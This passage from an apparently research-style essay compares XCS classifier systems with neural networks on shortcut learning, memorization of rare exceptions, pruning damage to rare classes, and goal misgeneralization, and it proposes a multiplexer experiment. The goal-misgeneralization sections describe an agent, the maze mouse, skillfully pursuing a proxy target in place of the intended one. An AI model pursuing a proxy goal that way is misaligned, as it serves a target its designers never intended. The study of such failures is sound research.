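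Chou and Hoang call this shortcut saturation and think it explains a surprising result. The table shows how many of 30 runs learned the true rule. A run counts if, at some point in training, the network correctly answered all 2048 test examples on which the shortcut fails.

| Share of training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
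| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Making exceptions rarer hurt the small networks, as it hurts XCS, but helped the larger ones. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that the evidence for saturation as the cause is only correlational. The one-layer networks also had large gradients from exceptions but stayed trapped, so those gradients are not enough for a network to escape.

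The failures at 50% probably have a different cause from the others. A shortcut that is right half the time carries no information, so these networks may have failed to find the true rule. In a version with three possible answers, where chance is one in three, none of the larger networks succeeded when the shortcut was right 33% of the time, but 90% succeeded when it was right 50% of the time and 93% when it was right 15% of the time.

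This result doesn't contradict the findings from the cheese mazes. Chou and Hoang never made exceptions rarer than one in ten, which is about the rate at which ordinary training recovered in the corner maze. Their networks also trained on the same roughly 1600 exceptions thousands of times, whereas the mouse kept getting new levels.

Networks can still lose a correct rule after learning it. Chou and Hoang tried stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training. At 90%, 21 of the 30 larger networks still found the true rule, but 15 of them later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance. Stein and colleagues describe another kind of forgetting, in which DQNs can lose the early steps of a long chain of actions. Replay, which made overgeneral rules worse in XCS, helps prevent this forgetting.

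### Giving rare situations more weight

In the imbalanced multiplexer, a rule like 0001#######:1 matches only rare inputs, so XCS gets little practice using it and little evidence for it. The mouse can practice fetching the cheese in every solvable level, because that is also the right thing to do when the cheese is in the corner. But it rarely gets evidence that going to the cheese is better than going to the corner.

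The remedies differ too. The higher breeding threshold that Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla used limits breeding in common niches whether or not their rules make mistakes, while PLR and ACCEL replay the levels with the highest estimated regret. Among the classifier-system methods, Lanzi's Specify is closer to PLR and ACCEL because it acts where prediction errors are unusually large.

Giving rare cases more weight may not help a large network, even when the designer knows which cases are rare. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied networks with many more parameters than they needed to fit the training data. Discarding some of the majority examples worked better than increasing the weight of minority examples, which failed.

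Their theoretical analysis suggests that networks are biased toward solutions that memorize fewer examples. A network that relies on the background has to memorize only the few pictures where the background is misleading. Giving these pictures extra weight doesn't change their number, so relying on the background still requires less memorization. Discarding ordinary pictures reduces this advantage.

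### Memorized exceptions

An XCS population of 800 rules has little room for special cases, but a large network can store many of them individually. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it often should. Feldman says a learner memorizes an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on the example but probably would not have without that example.

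The argument starts from the observation that most real data has a long tail, with a few common subtypes and a great many rare ones. In a data set of n examples, some subtypes appear only once. Such a subtype may make up about one in n future cases, which makes it worth learning, or it may be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. These two possibilities can't be distinguished from a single example, so a learner has to memorize both kinds to achieve the best expected accuracy.

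Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, where the nth most common subtype is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the examples are then the only example of their subtype. A learner that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

A neural network can memorize an input it has seen only once, whereas XCS would probably delete the rule for such an input before the input came up again. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization can also help a learner handle new combinations of rare features.

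However, a network can memorize exceptions without learning what they have in common. The 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show this on three data sets: the bird pictures, celebrity photos in which blond men were rare, and pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" usually signaled a contradiction. The first three columns of results are for standard training.

| Data set | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Worst group, test, with group DRO and early stopping |
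| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

The networks fitted almost every rare training example but still did badly on new rare examples. Such a network has something like a default hierarchy. It answers based on the background unless the picture matches a stored exception, and each exception is about as narrow as a rule with no # symbols.

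Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains the network to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. The designer has to define the groups in advance. The method helped little on its own, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. It worked much better when early stopping or, on the two image tasks, a strong penalty on large parameters kept the network from fitting every example.

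Minimax regret also focuses on the worst cases, but in the cheese mazes the training program could keep generating new levels, so a mouse couldn't do well in training by memorizing a fixed set of exceptions.

### Pruning is closer to deletion than to subsumption

Engineers often shrink a trained network by pruning it, which means setting many of its weights, the numbers it learned, to zero. Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that the damage falls mainly on unusual examples (*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, 2019). They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% lowered overall accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. On average,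 the classes that lost accuracy lost far more than the others gained.

Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually gave different answers. At 90% pruning, these were about 10% of the test images. They were hard even for an unpruned network, which correctly classified about 40% of a sample of them, compared with 77% of all images. Not all of them were valid exceptions, since in a study with 85 people about 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images. In the same study, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images.

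Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rarity more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, testing four pruning methods on chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. In the X-ray data, the most common class had 507 times as many training images as the rarest. Under every method, rarer classes generally lost more accuracy and lost it earlier. The best method, SNIP, keeps the weights that most affect the training loss. But SNIP pruned the networks before they trained on the medical images, while two of the other methods pruned them afterward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which weights are kept.

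Subsumption in XCS is a poor parallel for pruning a trained network. Subsumption removes a narrow rule only when a more general rule seems to cover the same situations, sometimes before XCS has used the narrow rule. Pruning removes something the network has already learned, and the usual method removes the smallest weights without checking whether other weights can compensate.

Random deletion in a classifier system is a closer match. Suppose 90% of 400 rules were deleted at random. A niche with 100 rules would almost certainly keep some of them, but a niche with four would have about a 66% chance of losing them all. Khalid and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for networks, that common diseases have redundant representations while rare ones depend on fewer pathways.

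They did not test this hypothesis directly, and one of their results fits it poorly. Random pruning quickly damaged common and rare classes alike, which would not happen if common classes had many independent copies. The maze and CoinRun experiments did not involve pruning, so they don't show whether pruning could bring back a proxy goal that training had corrected.

### Do networks contain competing rules?

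A classifier system's rules are separate objects that the program can score, copy and delete, but a neural network has no such list of rules. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that image classifiers spread shortcuts throughout the network. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and later layers mostly by losing the correct one. An operator like absumption would therefore have no single item to narrow in such a network.

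*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) nevertheless describes training as a competition. In its model, each training example is a player that pulls the network toward either the shortcut or the correct feature, and the pull that agrees better with the current update gets stronger. The paper concludes that training on all the data at once favors the shortcut, while training on small random batches favors the correct feature. In an experiment with colored digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on color. But the model assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature, which is the point in dispute.

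Chou and Hoang offer more direct evidence from inside a network. In larger networks that learned the true rule, an attention head (a component that selects which inputs to use) changed from implementing the shortcut to implementing the rule. This looks more like one rule being revised than one of two competing rules prevailing.

The idea that networks learn shortcuts first has better support. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a simple task in which the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the network also learned color quickly and the digits later.

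Rule learners and networks differ in what makes a feature easy to learn. In XCS, a rule spreads if it looks accurate and matches many inputs. In a network, learning also depends on how easily the network can extract the feature from its input, as the extra copies of the dish grid showed. This sensitivity to ease of extraction may be the networks' counterpart to the weaknesses Kovacs found in strength-based systems and XCS.

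### A rule about actions is not a goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary shortcut learning because goal misgeneralization involves a mistaken reward function, not just a mistaken policy. A classifier rule is part of a policy, since it recommends one action for a set of inputs. When the ZCS animal moves south in the wrong cell of the corridor, its failure is a loss of competence, not the skillful pursuit of another target. By contrast, no single condition-action rule describes the behavior of a mouse that finds the corner of an unfamiliar maze.

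The argument from frequency still holds despite this objection. The arithmetic behind Theorem 1 would apply equally to a mouse that froze whenever the cheese was away from the corner. Rarity can therefore explain why training fails to correct a mistake, whether the mistake is a rule or a goal. But neither rarity nor classifier-system theory explains why the agent skillfully pursues something else rather than freezing.

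### An experiment with both kinds of learner

A direct test would give XCS and a small neural network the same task with the same exceptions. The network would predict the reward for each answer. One candidate task is the 11-bit multiplexer with an added twelfth digit that matches the right answer 99% of the time. The intended solution ignores the twelfth digit, while the shortcut copies it. Both learners would receive the same inputs, try answers at random while learning, and get a reward of 1000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

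There are 4096 possible inputs, and the twelfth digit is wrong in half of them. The experimenter would keep half of these exceptions out of training. Accuracy on the unseen exceptions would show whether a learner had found the intended solution or only memorized the exceptions it was trained on.

The exception rate would stay at 1% while the experimenter changed one condition at a time. The table gives predictions, not results.

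| Change | Prediction for XCS | Prediction for the network if the parallel holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less capacity | The shortcut gains, since it needs four rules and the full solution needs 32 | The shortcut gains |
| More tolerance | Raising ε0 from 10 to 30 makes the shortcut acceptable, since its expected error is about 20 | Stopping at 98% of the best average reward instead of 99.9% does the same, since the shortcut earns 99% |
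| Exceptions in bursts instead of evenly spaced | The shortcut looks accurate more of the time | Accuracy on exceptions falls between bursts |
| Repeated training on stored exceptions | The shortcut's error stays high for longer | Accuracy rises on unseen exceptions as well as stored ones |
| Compression | Subsumption removes rules that apply only to exceptions | Pruning lowers accuracy on exceptions first |

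The compression test would also distinguish two kinds of correct rule. The rule 0001#######0:1 applies only to exceptions, and the overgeneral rule ###########0:1 can absorb it. The rule 0001########:1 ignores the twelfth digit, so neither shortcut rule matches all the inputs it does, and neither can absorb it. Subsumption should therefore be less of a risk once XCS has found the fully general solution.

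If bursts of exceptions hurt XCS but not the network, forgetting would not be a shared cause, even if both reached the same accuracy. If repeated training helped the network only on stored exceptions, it would be memorizing them, as the bird classifiers did.

An agent cannot show skilled pursuit of the wrong goal in a task with a single step. Testing XCS for this behavior would require many small mazes with the cheese usually in one corner, and XCS would first have to learn to navigate layouts it had never seen. In Maze5 and Woods14, it had only one layout each to learn.
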